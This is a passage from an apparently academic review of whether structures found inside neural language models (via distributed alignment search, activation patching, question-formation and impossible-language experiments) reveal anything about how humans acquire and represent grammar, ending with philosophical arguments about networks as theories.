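Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called cases of this type "interpretability illusions". DAS is vulnerable to them because it selects directions by their effect on the output, and these directions do affect the output. According to Sutter and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating an intervention and depend on what one means by a cause. In the toy example, the altered vector (0.5, 0.5) is unlike any that the model computes for a real sentence, so one check is to compare altered vectors with ordinary ones.

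### Controls that can make the test fail

The researcher should choose a simple type of map before she sees any results. Otherwise she can keep making the map more complex until the hypothesis passes the test. But a failure with a linear map doesn't show that the structure is absent.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, avoided learning a map by using activation patching, which copies the complete output of one component from the source to the base. The components included attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another. Patching individual components also addresses a gap in the English study by Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald. They intervened on the vectors that all the components produce together, and two constructions could produce similar vectors using different heads.

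In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the same few heads mattered across the seven filler–gap constructions, especially two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from 0). A control task, recalling which country a capital city belongs to, showed a different pattern. Kumon and Yanaka also found that strengthening the components they identified made the model more accurate on tests of grammatical acceptability, so the components matter beyond the sentences used to find them.

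The same method gave a negative result for words like *any* and *ever*, which need a suitable context such as negation or a question. *No student liked any* is a possible start to a sentence, but *The student liked any* is not. Some linguists have tried to explain all the suitable contexts by a single logical property. Kumon and Yanaka found no common mechanism across eight of these contexts, and the components that mattered varied between contexts. This makes their positive result for filler–gap dependencies more convincing, because the method evidently doesn't always find a shared mechanism.

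Like probes, these tests need an untrained network for comparison. If a direction controls an untrained network's output, that must be due to the fitting procedure rather than anything the network learned. Arora and colleagues found that DAS had some effect even on a Pythia model with random initial weights.

They also gave it arbitrary targets, adapting Hewitt and Liang's control task for probes. In a test of pronoun gender, for instance, they replaced *he* with *dog* and *she* with *give*. No mechanism in the model links a man's name to *dog*, so a method that succeeds here is forcing the output. The table shows the average score and selectivity (the real score minus the control score) over all 29 tasks for the 1-billion-parameter model.

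| Source of the direction | Score on the real words | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Linear probe | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Difference between the two classes' average vectors | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS has by far the largest effect on the real words, but it loses most of its advantage once its effect on arbitrary words is subtracted. The probe's selectivity is higher than its score because its direction sometimes pushed the arbitrary words the wrong way. The probe's result also suggests that the model uses some of the information that probes recover, which probing alone leaves open. The probe was trained without using the model's output, yet copying its direction changed that output far more than copying a random one.

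The English filler–gap study used DAS because Arora and colleagues had found it the most effective method, but the study did not use an untrained network or arbitrary words as controls. The cross-linguistic study added arbitrary words as a control, and the directions it found had significantly less effect on them than on the real words of other languages.

Testing on unseen constructions is the most demanding check, provided the words are new as well. Kumon and Yanaka point out that in the English study some output words appeared in both training and testing, even when animacy changed. When they tested DAS on a completely separate vocabulary, its results varied widely, while those of activation patching stayed consistent. A better test of a learned direction would therefore hold out the construction, its nouns and verbs, and the words the model must choose between.

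## Finding out whether data, objective or architecture produced the structure

A network may use a structure only because its designer left it no alternative, as with the trees in Kim's neural grammar. If a network without that restriction learns to treat sentences as nested phrases, the structure is much more likely to have come from the training text. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) says the debate over innate knowledge needs examples of learners that prefer a linguistic constraint without any inborn bias specific to language, and such a network would be one.

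Any finite text is consistent with many rules, so every network needs an inductive bias to settle on one of them. That bias can come from the architecture, the starting weights, the length of training or the training objective, which specifies what the network learns to predict. To find the source of a structure, researchers change one of these factors, or the text itself, then retrain the network and check whether the structure still appears.

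### Training data that fit two rules

English yes/no questions are a convenient test because most fit both a hierarchical rule (move the main verb's auxiliary) and a linear rule (move the first auxiliary). Researchers train a network on questions that fit both, then test it on sentences for which the rules produce different questions.

| | Statement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Training | My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Both rules: Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
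| Test | My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Hierarchical: Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? Linear: Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, ran this test on 1,200 recurrent networks. They trained 100 networks, each from different random starting weights, for every combination of six architectures and two simplified versions of English. The networks were also trained to copy statements, including some with phrases like "the walrus who doesn't sing", so the test sentences were not a completely new type.

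Only one architecture strongly preferred the correct auxiliary. It combined a kind of recurrent unit called a GRU with attention, which let the network look back at each word of the statement. Without attention, the same unit chose the first auxiliary almost every time. The training sentences were identical, so this difference came from the architecture. The text also mattered, because all six architectures chose the correct auxiliary more often in a version of English where auxiliaries agreed with their subjects (*does* or *do*), which gives an extra clue to phrase structure. Chance also played a part, since one network of a type that usually failed was nearly perfect.

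These scores count only the first word of the question. The most successful architecture got the whole question right about 3% of the time. In 21% of its outputs it fronted the correct auxiliary but also left it in place, a mistake children often make. In another 24% it fronted the correct auxiliary but deleted the one in the relative clause, as in *could his newt who giggle could swim*. Children in an earlier experiment never made this mistake.

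Transformers at first seemed no better. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers had a strong preference for linear rules and attributed their success on tests of syntax to their massive training sets.

### Predicting the whole sentence

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) noticed that the networks in the earlier failures had also all been trained to produce a question from a statement, but not to predict the statement itself. To see whether this mattered, they trained small transformers from scratch with five objectives.

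| Objective | What the network learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every word of the statement and the question |
| Prefix language modelling | Every word of the question, given the statement |
| Sequence-to-sequence | The same, with separate components for reading and writing |
| Classification | Only the auxiliary that starts the question |
| Cloze completion | The auxiliaries missing from the question |

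The five tasks were forming questions in English, forming questions in German, turning active sentences into passives, changing past tense to present, and choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. Nearly all the networks mastered sentences like those in training. Only networks trained on language modelling scored consistently high on the test sentences in all five tasks. On English questions they averaged about 76% over five random seeds, and some seeds reached 100%.

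Prefix language modelling provides the cleanest comparison because it keeps the architecture and sentences the same and removes only the need to predict the statement. Its best average on English questions was 60%, with a deeper network, although some versions matched language modelling on German questions and passives. Ahuja and colleagues also retrained a GRU, which learned the hierarchical rule when trained as a language model but not as a sequence-to-sequence model. The objective therefore caused some of what had looked like a limit of recurrent architectures.

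The length of training also matters. After about 9,000 training steps, the language models still chose the correct auxiliary in only 5% of test questions, although they already handled ordinary questions well. A researcher who stopped training then would have concluded that the models had learned the linear rule.

The networks had learned both the linear and the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues took a network that scored 30% on the test questions after 15,000 steps and switched off some of its attention heads. One subset of the remaining heads scored 100%, and another scored 0% while still handling ordinary questions perfectly. The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so it wasn't creating the rules by itself. Both subsets remained detectable for the rest of training, even as the whole network's behaviour became more hierarchical. When they added 10,000 examples that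 fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find any part that followed the linear one. Ambiguous text had evidently produced both mechanisms. The interventions used to find mechanisms also need careful interpretation, since a hierarchical mechanism can exist inside a network that mostly behaves as if it had learned the linear rule.

### When the hierarchical rule is simpler

A rule that moves the first auxiliary sounds simpler than one that has to find the main verb. Ahuja and colleagues argue that this changes when a learner has to predict whole sentences, because a grammar built from phrases can describe all the words more compactly. They tested this by adapting Perfors and colleagues' comparison of grammars to the agreement task. Their context-free grammar makes a verb agree with its subject (*my zebras by the yak swim*), while their regular grammar makes it agree with the nearest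 noun (*my zebras by the yak swims*). Both grammars fit the two sets of training sentences, one with 120 sentence types and the other with 12. The table gives log probabilities, where closer to zero is better.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
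| Memorized list | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any category can follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the regular grammar fits the sentences slightly better than the context-free grammar, but it needs 63 rules instead of 38 and scores 229 worse overall. With 12 types, the grammar with almost no structure scores best. Transformers trained on the 120 types chose the hierarchically correct main verb nearly 100% of the time. Those trained on the 12 types did so about half the time, so they favored neither rule.

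The match is suggestive, but it rests on two data sets that differ in variety, so any theory in which varied sentences help a network generalize would predict the same result. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation and leave open whether the transformers contain anything like these grammars. Their comparison also changes two things at once, because the grammar with richer phrases also has hierarchical agreement. Testing all four combinations of grammar and rule, as Berwick and colleagues had asked for, would be better here too.

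### How much text a shared mechanism needs

These experiments used artificial sentences, but a claim about children depends on how much ordinary language a learner needs. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) examined this for filler–gap dependencies, using a small transformer trained on the BabyLM corpus. The corpus contains about 100 million words, roughly as many as an English-speaking child hears by the age of 12, from conversation, children's television subtitles, simplified encyclopedia articles and similar text. They applied distributed alignment search to copies of the network saved at 19 points in training, and tested whether a direction learned from one construction worked on another. The constructions were direct questions and topicalization (*Actually, the book the student read*), which is almost absent from speech to children.

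The effect of copying a direction was close to zero after 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words). It reached a score of about 3 after 10 million and passed 8, which Desai and Nair count as strong, only after about 50 million. At 100 million, the average scores were:

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

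The network had therefore learned something the two constructions share, but much of what it learned was specific to one construction. Directions also worked better when the two sentences were both about people or both about things. Desai and Nair had expected the common construction to help the rare one more than the reverse, but found the opposite. The difference disappeared with further training.

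The weak score after 1 million tokens is reassuring, as it would be in an untrained network. The comparison with children is less secure. Infants show some sensitivity to filler–gap dependencies at about 18 months, and BabyLM equates 10 million words with the input of a child aged two to five, so the network seems to be years late. But all the saved copies come from a single training run. The copy saved at 10 million tokens had been trained on each sentence only about once, and a network trained repeatedly on the same 10 million might have learned more. Training a separate network on each amount of text would settle this. The study also has no common scale on which to compare an infant's reactions with the effect of changing a vector.

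### Putting a theory into the starting weights

If ordinary networks need too much text, a researcher can give one a bias and see whether it helps. McCoy, Grant and colleagues did this with a theory of syllables in *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning* (2020). In Optimality Theory, a framework from generative linguistics, all languages share the same constraints but rank them differently. The paper used four constraints: syllables should begin with a consonant, they should not end with one, and speakers should neither insert nor delete sounds. A language that ranks the last two highest leaves the form *kep* unchanged. Others delete the *p* to make *ke*, or add a vowel to make *ke.pa*. The 24 possible rankings produce eight different patterns.

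The researchers used meta-learning to instill these constraints in the network rather than writing them in directly. They generated 20,000 artificial languages that obey the theory and trained the network briefly on each. After each language, they adjusted the network's starting weights so that the same training would have worked better, then began the next language from the adjusted weights. The final network had the same architecture as an ordinary one and differed only in its starting weights.

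After 100 examples of a new language, a network with meta-learned starting weights got 98.8% of unseen words right, while one with random starting weights got 6.5%. The meta-learned network could also handle consonants and vowels missing from those examples, because it had learned during meta-learning which sounds were consonants and which were vowels.

Languages that the theory rules out became difficult, but not impossible, for this network to learn. In one test, the researchers reversed one or both of the syllable constraints, for example by requiring syllables to end in a consonant. The network needed 5.6 times as many examples for such languages, compared with 1.2 times for the random network. In another test, they let the ranking vary with word shape, so that words with two vowels followed one ranking and words with three followed another. These languages took 97 times as many examples,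 compared with 3.6 times for the random network. A language without a consistent ranking has more to learn, and the random network's 3.6 gives a rough idea of how much of the difficulty comes from that.

*Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy 2026) takes this as evidence that neural networks can embody generative theories as well as usage-based ones, with "impossible" softened to "improbable". The paper also reports that the network generalized well to words longer than any it had seen, which is only partly true. The network did well on five-sound words after examples of at most four sounds, but it had seen five-sound words during meta-learning. On six-sound words, which it had not seen during meta-learning, its accuracy was 59%.

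The experiment can't support the theory of syllables, since the researchers supplied that theory themselves. It does show what a learner would achieve if the theory were part of it. McCoy reports that he and Thomas Griffiths have since done the same for syntax, but critics say the resulting networks still need almost as much text to learn.

### Languages that humans are not supposed to learn

Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones, and that we therefore can't learn anything about human language from them. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by altering English text and training GPT-2 from scratch on each version. They shuffled the words in some versions, either at random or by a fixed rule, and reversed all or part of each sentence in others. In the subtlest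 versions, they moved the marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural to four words or four tokens after the verb, since linguists often say that no human grammar has rules that depend on counting words.

Kallini and colleagues measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Unaltered English (or the version closest to it) always had the lowest perplexity. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by shuffles with a different fixed order for each sentence length. Reversed text came much closer to English, and the counting languages differed very little from it. In a more specific test, the models predicted the verb marker most confidently when it came directly after the verb. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 shares a bias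 with people towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. *Language Re-generation* (2026) cites later work that identifies locality as the main reason for such differences.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that GPT-2 learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. They argue that the difficult ones were random or had a separate random order for every sentence length, which would be hard for any learner. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, which shares two authors with the original study, replies that every altered language was harder than English. It also argues that a model can be useful without failing on impossible languages, because people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and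 as accurately as real Italian. Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiment because the real and impossible rules engaged different brain regions.

Bowers and Mitchell are right about the random shuffles. If ten different words have only one sensible order in English, shuffling gives them about 3.6 million equally likely orders, which multiplies even an ideal learner's perplexity by about 4.5. Their argument is weaker for fixed rules. Reversing a sentence, or reordering it by a rule that depends on its length, doesn't change how probable the sentence is, so a learner that had mastered the rule would end up with the same perplexity as for English. Any remaining gap in perplexity therefore reflects the learner. But it doesn't show a specifically human bias, because a complicated rule might take any learner longer to learn. The syllable study could compare its biased network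 with an unbiased one, but there is no similar baseline for GPT-2.

Later studies in other languages disagree. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 on matching text in 12 languages. Every real language was easier for the model than its own altered versions, except that Italian with neighbouring tokens swapped was about as easy as real Italian. But Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three, so perplexity didn't separate real languages from impossible ones in general. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) tested nine languages and found that GPT-2 mostly learned the real and altered versions equally well, and sometimes learned the altered one more easily. Limited computing time meant that this study used only one run per version, whereas *Anything Goes?* used three. The two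 studies also differed in their text and tokenization, and it is hard to tell which of these differences matters.

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap shrinks as models grow. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the altered text than on the matching unaltered text.

| | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
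|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58% | 37% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 13% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Last part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Size is probably not the main reason. Most of the drop occurs between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, which is only about four times as large, and the gap for fixed shuffles hardly changes between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Jia and colleagues started with Llama and Qwen models that had already learned English from enormous amounts of text. These models might have learned to convert the altered sentences back. The experiment therefore changes size, earlier training and architecture together, and can't show what a large model would learn from an impossible language alone.

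### From a network's learning to a child's

A network's success is evidence against the need for an inborn bias only if its input resembles a child's, and in the question experiments it does not. Those networks received tens of thousands of statements paired with the matching questions, and a label marking when to form a question. Children hear questions in conversation and presumably build their own from what they want to ask. The BabyLM data is more realistic in amount and content, but it is still text, already divided into words and without the situations in which a child hears speech.

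Even with perfect input, a network's success would show only one way children could learn the structure, as the 2018 study acknowledges. Errors and timing are better evidence of how children actually learn it. The GRU made errors that children don't make, and the BabyLM model learned later than children do.

The architecture may also supply what the theory says is innate. In the 2018 study, adding attention to one recurrent unit changed the rule it learned, so a nativist could reply that attention served as the inborn constraint. But attention is also useful for tasks unrelated to language, so the result still counts against a constraint specific to grammar, though not against the need for some bias. The syllable network shows the risk more clearly, because nobody could have found its bias by reading a description of its architecture. McCoy suggests that commercial models may have acquired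 similar biases from the computer code in their training data.

A model's failure is just as hard to interpret. Desai and Nair conclude from their model's slow progress that learners need biases specific to language. Their results suggest that children have some advantage over this network, but it could be a general one, such as a different kind of memory, or come from hearing language in a social setting. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose an experiment that could help separate these explanations. They would limit a transformer's memory, which can in effect hold long stretches of text perfectly, then retrain the model and check whether it gets better at telling possible languages from impossible ones. If it did, a limit that isn't specific to language would explain part of the human pattern, provided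 the network's limit resembles the one on human memory.

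## What a structure found in a model shows about human language

Suppose a researcher finds one direction in a language model's vectors that keeps track of fillers across many constructions, and it passes every test so far. It reappears when she retrains the model from other starting values. Copying it changes the model's predictions as she expected, and it came from the training text rather than from anything she built in. Writing S for this structure, she may be tempted to argue as follows:

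1. The model prefers the same sentences as English speakers.
2. It does so by using S.
3. Therefore, English speakers also use S.

### The missing premise

Finding a structure in a model doesn't show that humans use the same structure, because two systems can do the same thing in different ways. Kodner, Payne and Heinz illustrate this in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* with an example from Guest and Martin (2023). Two clocks look identical from the outside and show the same time, but one is digital and the other analogue. Someone who has opened only the digital clock would be wrong to conclude that the other is digital too.

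If a network works the way speakers do, it should behave the way they do, but behaving like speakers doesn't show that it works like them. According to Kodner and colleagues, Guest and Martin accept only inferences that start from the mechanism. A researcher who already has independent grounds for treating a network as a model of cognition can predict that it will behave like people. If it doesn't, she should reject that network as a model, but not networks in general.

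The argument becomes valid if she adds the premise that any system with these preferences must use S. It also becomes valid if she adds the weaker premise that this model and English speakers arrive at their preferences in the same way, at the level of detail at which she defines S. Testing more sentences can rule out some alternatives to S, but agreement between the model and speakers on any number of sentences doesn't guarantee either premise.

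Finding S in the model can still make it more probable that speakers use S. Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.5 that they do. If a network would develop S with probability 0.9 when speakers use it and 0.3 when they don't, finding S raises her probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If a network would develop S with probability 0.9 either way, perhaps because S is easy for that architecture to learn, her probability stays at 0.5. The finding is therefore informative only if whether the network develops S depends on whether speakers use it. It might, because the task has few good solutions or because speakers who use S leave traces of it in their writing. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, and much of the dispute over language models is in effect about them.

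The premise about behaviour also needs care. Kodner and colleagues found that in two-thirds of the subject–verb agreement items in BLiMP, a widely used set of sentence pairs, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between them, but the verb always agrees with the first noun. A model could therefore get a perfect score by matching the verb to the first noun, without representing phrases.

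They consider errors more revealing. Children often say *feeled* for *felt*, and such errors make up 5% to 10% of the relevant verb forms in studies of German, English and Spanish. The reverse error, giving a regular verb an irregular past tense such as *wang* for *winged*, accounts for about 0.2% in English. According to Kodner and colleagues, neural networks have become more accurate over decades but still fail to reproduce this asymmetry. Models also differ from adults. Suzuki and Sugawara cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, who found that language models underpredict how much difficulty people have with sentences that at first suggest the wrong structure.

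### Networks as theories

Some researchers think a network can itself be a theory of language. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (Baroni, 2022) treats an untrained architecture as a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars. Training it on one language produces a grammar that predicts which sentences an idealized speaker would accept. Portelance and Jasbi draw a similar distinction for grammar induction models.

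A theory has to favour some grammars over others, so Baroni needs to show that architectures aren't blank slates. He cites an experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks on only four examples: *aabaa* → *b*, *bbabb* → *a*, *aaaaa* → *a* and *bbbbb* → *b*. In each example, the output is both the middle letter and the third letter, so the networks could learn either rule. They then tested the networks on inputs such as *aaabaaa*, where the middle letter is *b* and the third is *a*. Transformers and recurrent networks with attention strongly preferred the middle letter, while recurrent networks without attention and convolutional networks strongly preferred the third. Since all the networks were trained on the same examples, the difference must come from their architectures.

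On this view, the researcher can propose S as part of a theory of English and compare the theory's predictions with those of other theories. Baroni complains that hardly anyone has taken networks seriously enough to do this. At a leading workshop in 2018, 12 of the 13 relevant papers studied the same type of recurrent network. In 2020, all nine relevant papers studied transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the choice. Researchers had switched because transformers were better engineering tools, which is a poor reason to change a theory of grammar.

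He also wants theories to predict things that nobody has noticed yet. In one study he worked on, a recurrent network stored the grammatical number of a distant subject in very few units. In *The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired*, those units would already hold the number of *kid* when the network reached *dogs*. The researchers therefore predicted more errors on *like* than on *is*, even though *is* is further from its subject. They found this pattern in networks and, more weakly, in people. This supports a shared mechanism better than a match between networks and people on familiar examples would, because people might easily have shown the opposite pattern.

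### Model systems and real patterns

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call a language model a model system, not a complete theory of language. Researchers study a model system because it is easier to experiment on than the thing they want to understand, as biologists do with fruit flies. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries from linguists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists, and Futrell and Mahowald replied to these in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*.

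A structure found in a model system gives the researcher a hypothesis about speakers. It also supports the conclusion that something unlike a brain can learn and represent that structure. Futrell and Mahowald regard language models as working proofs of concept for usage-based approaches, in which grammar is gradient and speakers learn it from experience.

Some researchers describe linguistic structures as "real patterns", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although most have never had the thought, so there may be nothing in their heads corresponding to this belief. Yet we can predict what people will do by attributing beliefs to them. In the same way, a phrase or a filler–gap dependency could be real without matching any single mechanism in a brain or a network.

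In their commentary, Nefdt and Ladyman question whether Futrell and Mahowald apply Dennett's idea of real patterns backwards. A standard example of a real pattern comes from the Game of Life, where a few simple rules for switching grid cells on and off produce complicated moving shapes. Futrell and Mahowald describe the reverse, a messy lower level with a tidy theory above it. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* replies that beliefs are the better comparison, since whatever underlies them in the brain is notoriously complex.

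That answers the objection, but treating S as a real pattern also changes the conclusion of the original argument from "speakers use S" to "S is a good way to describe and predict what speakers do". The researcher no longer needs the premise about shared mechanisms, but she needs evidence from speakers that S predicts their behaviour, which linguists could collect without a network. Finding S in the network would then show that the pattern doesn't depend on having a human brain.

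### Models of what is possible

Suzuki and Sugawara assume that a network and a mind may have nothing in common internally. Even then, the network can serve as a "minimal model" and provide the how-possibly explanation described at the start of the report, here that a learner could acquire S without an inborn bias towards it. But experts must find that explanation credible, given what they know about children and language. A network that learned S from trillions of words would therefore be weak evidence, while one that learned it from as much conversation as a child hears would be stronger, especially if networks of other designs also learned it that way.

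In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that networks can capture the "modal structure" of language, meaning facts about what could or would happen as opposed to what did. They draw a comparison with Kepler's model of the solar system, which implies that Venus must show a full set of phases because its orbit lies inside the Earth's, but which contains no forces. Similarly, a language model could correctly represent which sentences are possible and how changing one word affects the rest without representing what happens in a speaker's head.

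The researcher can draw this conclusion without assuming anything about shared mechanisms, but the conclusion is weak. Ladyman and Nefdt allow that even Earth-centred astronomy captured some modal structure, since it predicted where the planets would appear. Ptolemy made those predictions using epicycles, which are circles whose centres move along other circles, but planets do not move that way. Similarly, S could help a model predict English without corresponding to anything in speakers.

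### The sceptics' case

Other linguists think that language models reveal little or nothing about human language. Futrell and Mahowald cite Fox and Katzir among those who hold that the models are too different from people to be relevant, and that they haven't learned key properties of language anyway. In their commentary, Bolhuis and colleagues call the models "useless for linguistics". They say the models are probabilistic and use vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words, whereas the mind contains a system that recursively builds hierarchical structures.

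*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* calls this contrast the "String Statistics Strawman". Children also learn from a stream of sound, yet nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. And a model can be both probabilistic and hierarchical, like the grammar used to analyse the telescope sentence at the start of this report. The reply is right that nothing rules out hierarchy in a network, but it doesn't show that a particular network builds hierarchies as people do, which the researcher's conclusion requires.

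Kodner and colleagues argue from known differences between language models and people. The models need several orders of magnitude more text than children do. They learn by backpropagation, a method of correcting weights that neuroscientists consider implausible in a brain, and they have exact access to thousands of preceding words, which human working memory does not provide. We don't look for jet fuel in birds because we know that animals don't burn it, and Kodner and colleagues see a network's mechanisms as similarly remote from ours. They do accept that networks can be useful for testing hypotheses.

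These differences make a shared mechanism less likely, but how much less depends on S. A network's perfect memory is a good reason to doubt that speakers store a distant filler in the same way. It matters less for the claim that questions and clefts involve a single type of dependency, because two systems with very different memories could each treat questions and clefts alike.

### Constraints that connect a network to language

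In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval asks when scientists may use a network to draw conclusions about anything outside it. They can't reason part by part from a generic network, one designed to learn from any kind of data, because its weights have no stated meaning. Kieval thinks probes and interventions don't solve this problem because they are "directed at the wrong target", explaining how the network works rather than the phenomenon being studied.

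Kieval's solution is to build knowledge of the phenomenon into the architecture. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, contains components designed to make its estimated distances between amino acids obey the triangle inequality, so that the distance between any two is no greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Researchers still can't interpret most of its internal representations, but constraints that suit the problem give them some reason to think the network has learned real features of proteins rather than accidental patterns in the data. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization".

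He explicitly sets aside networks used as models of cognition, so applying his view to linguistics extends it. The extended view implies that a grammar with neural rule probabilities would represent English better than GPT-2 does, because a linguist chose the form of its rules for linguistic reasons. But a constraint, such as the trees in Kim's grammar, can't also be a finding, so a constrained network is most informative about what its designer left open. For example, nothing forced Kim's grammar to use one of its symbols mostly for prepositional phrases, so that result could count as a discovery.

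### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

The researcher could defend her missing premise by arguing that a hard enough task has few solutions. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the contravariance principle. If only a few mechanisms can handle language, a network and a speaker who both handle it well probably use similar mechanisms.

Philip Resnik, one of the commentators, doubts this. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything humans have ever written, and whose brains we can examine. He asks why anyone would expect those brains to work like ours. He thinks language differs from vision, where the principle has some support, because language divides into very distinct subproblems. He also points out that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields while dolphins use echoes, so two animals can solve the same problem with unrelated mechanisms.

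*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* answers that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal if they suddenly had sharks that were easy to examine. They would have to reconsider what catching prey requires, and could look for a more abstract level at which the two animals' mechanisms match. On the subproblems, the reply cites experiments from the 1990s as evidence that people process sound, syntax and meaning together rather than separately.

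The reply about sharks is a good defence of studying language models, but it doesn't support the convergence premise. Dolphin scientists might learn a lot from sharks, but they would be wrong to conclude from them that dolphins sense electric fields. Even according to that reply, convergence may not happen in practice, and more work is needed to find out.

In vision, networks trained to recognize objects make errors like those of people and other primates, and their successive layers predict activity in successive areas of the visual system. Suzuki and Sugawara treat this as the standard a language model would have to meet before it could explain how speakers work. They take two requirements from Cao and Yamins. The model has to receive the same type of input as people and predict a broad range of their behaviour. Its internal states also have to map onto brain activity through the same kind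 of transformation that relates one person's brain to another's.

Language models don't yet meet this standard. Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021 that transformers predicted a substantial part of people's brain responses to sentences, but untrained transformers also had some success. Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed some of the data and attributed much of the predictive success to simple variables such as sentence length and word position. Suzuki and Sugawara add that neuroscientists know too little about the stages of language processing to say what a successful match would look like. In a survey, specialists disagreed about where Broca's area is, although textbooks have long treated it as central to language.

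Networks can also be compared with each other. Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, mentions the hypothesis that large models of different designs converge on similar representations, but says it needs more rigorous testing on language. The grammar induction results suggest otherwise, since the two neural grammars that scored almost the same on German found different phrases. However, both were far from solving the task, and the contravariance principle predicts convergence only among systems that succeed at a hard task.

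If models with different architectures, trained on different text, all tracked fillers in the same way, Resnik would have less reason to doubt convergence. Even then, the networks might share a solution because they all learn by predicting text, so evidence from human errors or brain activity would be more persuasive. If equally capable models instead tracked fillers in several unrelated ways, there would be little reason to expect speakers to share the mechanism found in any particular model.

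### Networks that can fit anything

Several sceptics, including Chomsky and Bolhuis, argue that a network's success with language is uninformative because networks can approximate anything. The argument draws on a 1989 theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Futrell and Mahowald explain the objection with epicycles. Enough epicycles can reproduce almost any path, so reproducing the planets' paths with them revealed nothing about why planets move.

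Chesi calls it risky for a generative linguist to argue that unlimited computational power disqualifies neural networks. The same argument would disqualify generative grammar, because unrestricted rewriting rules, a more general form of the rules in a phrase structure grammar, can carry out any computation that a computer can. Chomsky's early work looked for restrictions that leave only the power language needs, and Chesi suggests doing the same with network architectures. Some types of network already handle unlimited recursion better than others.

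The theorem also concerns only whether suitable weights exist, not whether training will find them, how much data that takes, or what the network will do with new kinds of sentence. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiment, all the architectures could fit the four examples, yet their predictions for the next one differed. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* argues that the surprise of the past decade is that the limits on what a large network can represent matter less than its soft preferences among the many solutions within those limits.

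Kodner and colleagues are sceptics, but they provide an argument against the objection. They draw on computational learning theory, which studies mathematically what a learner can acquire from given data and computing time. According to its results, no practical learner can acquire every possible language from every kind of data. A learner that succeeds with limited data must therefore be restricted in some way, even if nobody has identified how. Kodner and colleagues use this to argue that children need inborn constraints, but it also means that flexibility alone can't explain how a network learns English from 100 million words. The argument weakens the objection less for a model trained on trillions of words.

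The objection is right that we can't conclude much about the structure of English just because a large network predicts it well. But the researcher's evidence is that the network developed S, and she can test whether flexibility explains that by training the same architecture on an artificial language that lacks S. Houghton and colleagues' control experiment showed that a network can develop structure that its training language lacks, at least in small amounts. If S regularly appeared in networks trained without it, about as strongly as in the original network, supporters would have to give up the argument. If S appeared only when the language contained it, universal approximation would no longer be a reason to dismiss the finding.

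### Whether a theory has to be readable

Piantadosi argues that large language models are theories of language and refute Chomsky's approach. He accepts that we don't understand their representations well but insists that the theory "is certainly in there". In their reply, Kodner and colleagues call it a category error to treat the models as theories, because a black box only makes predictions and doesn't provide the explanation a scientific theory requires.

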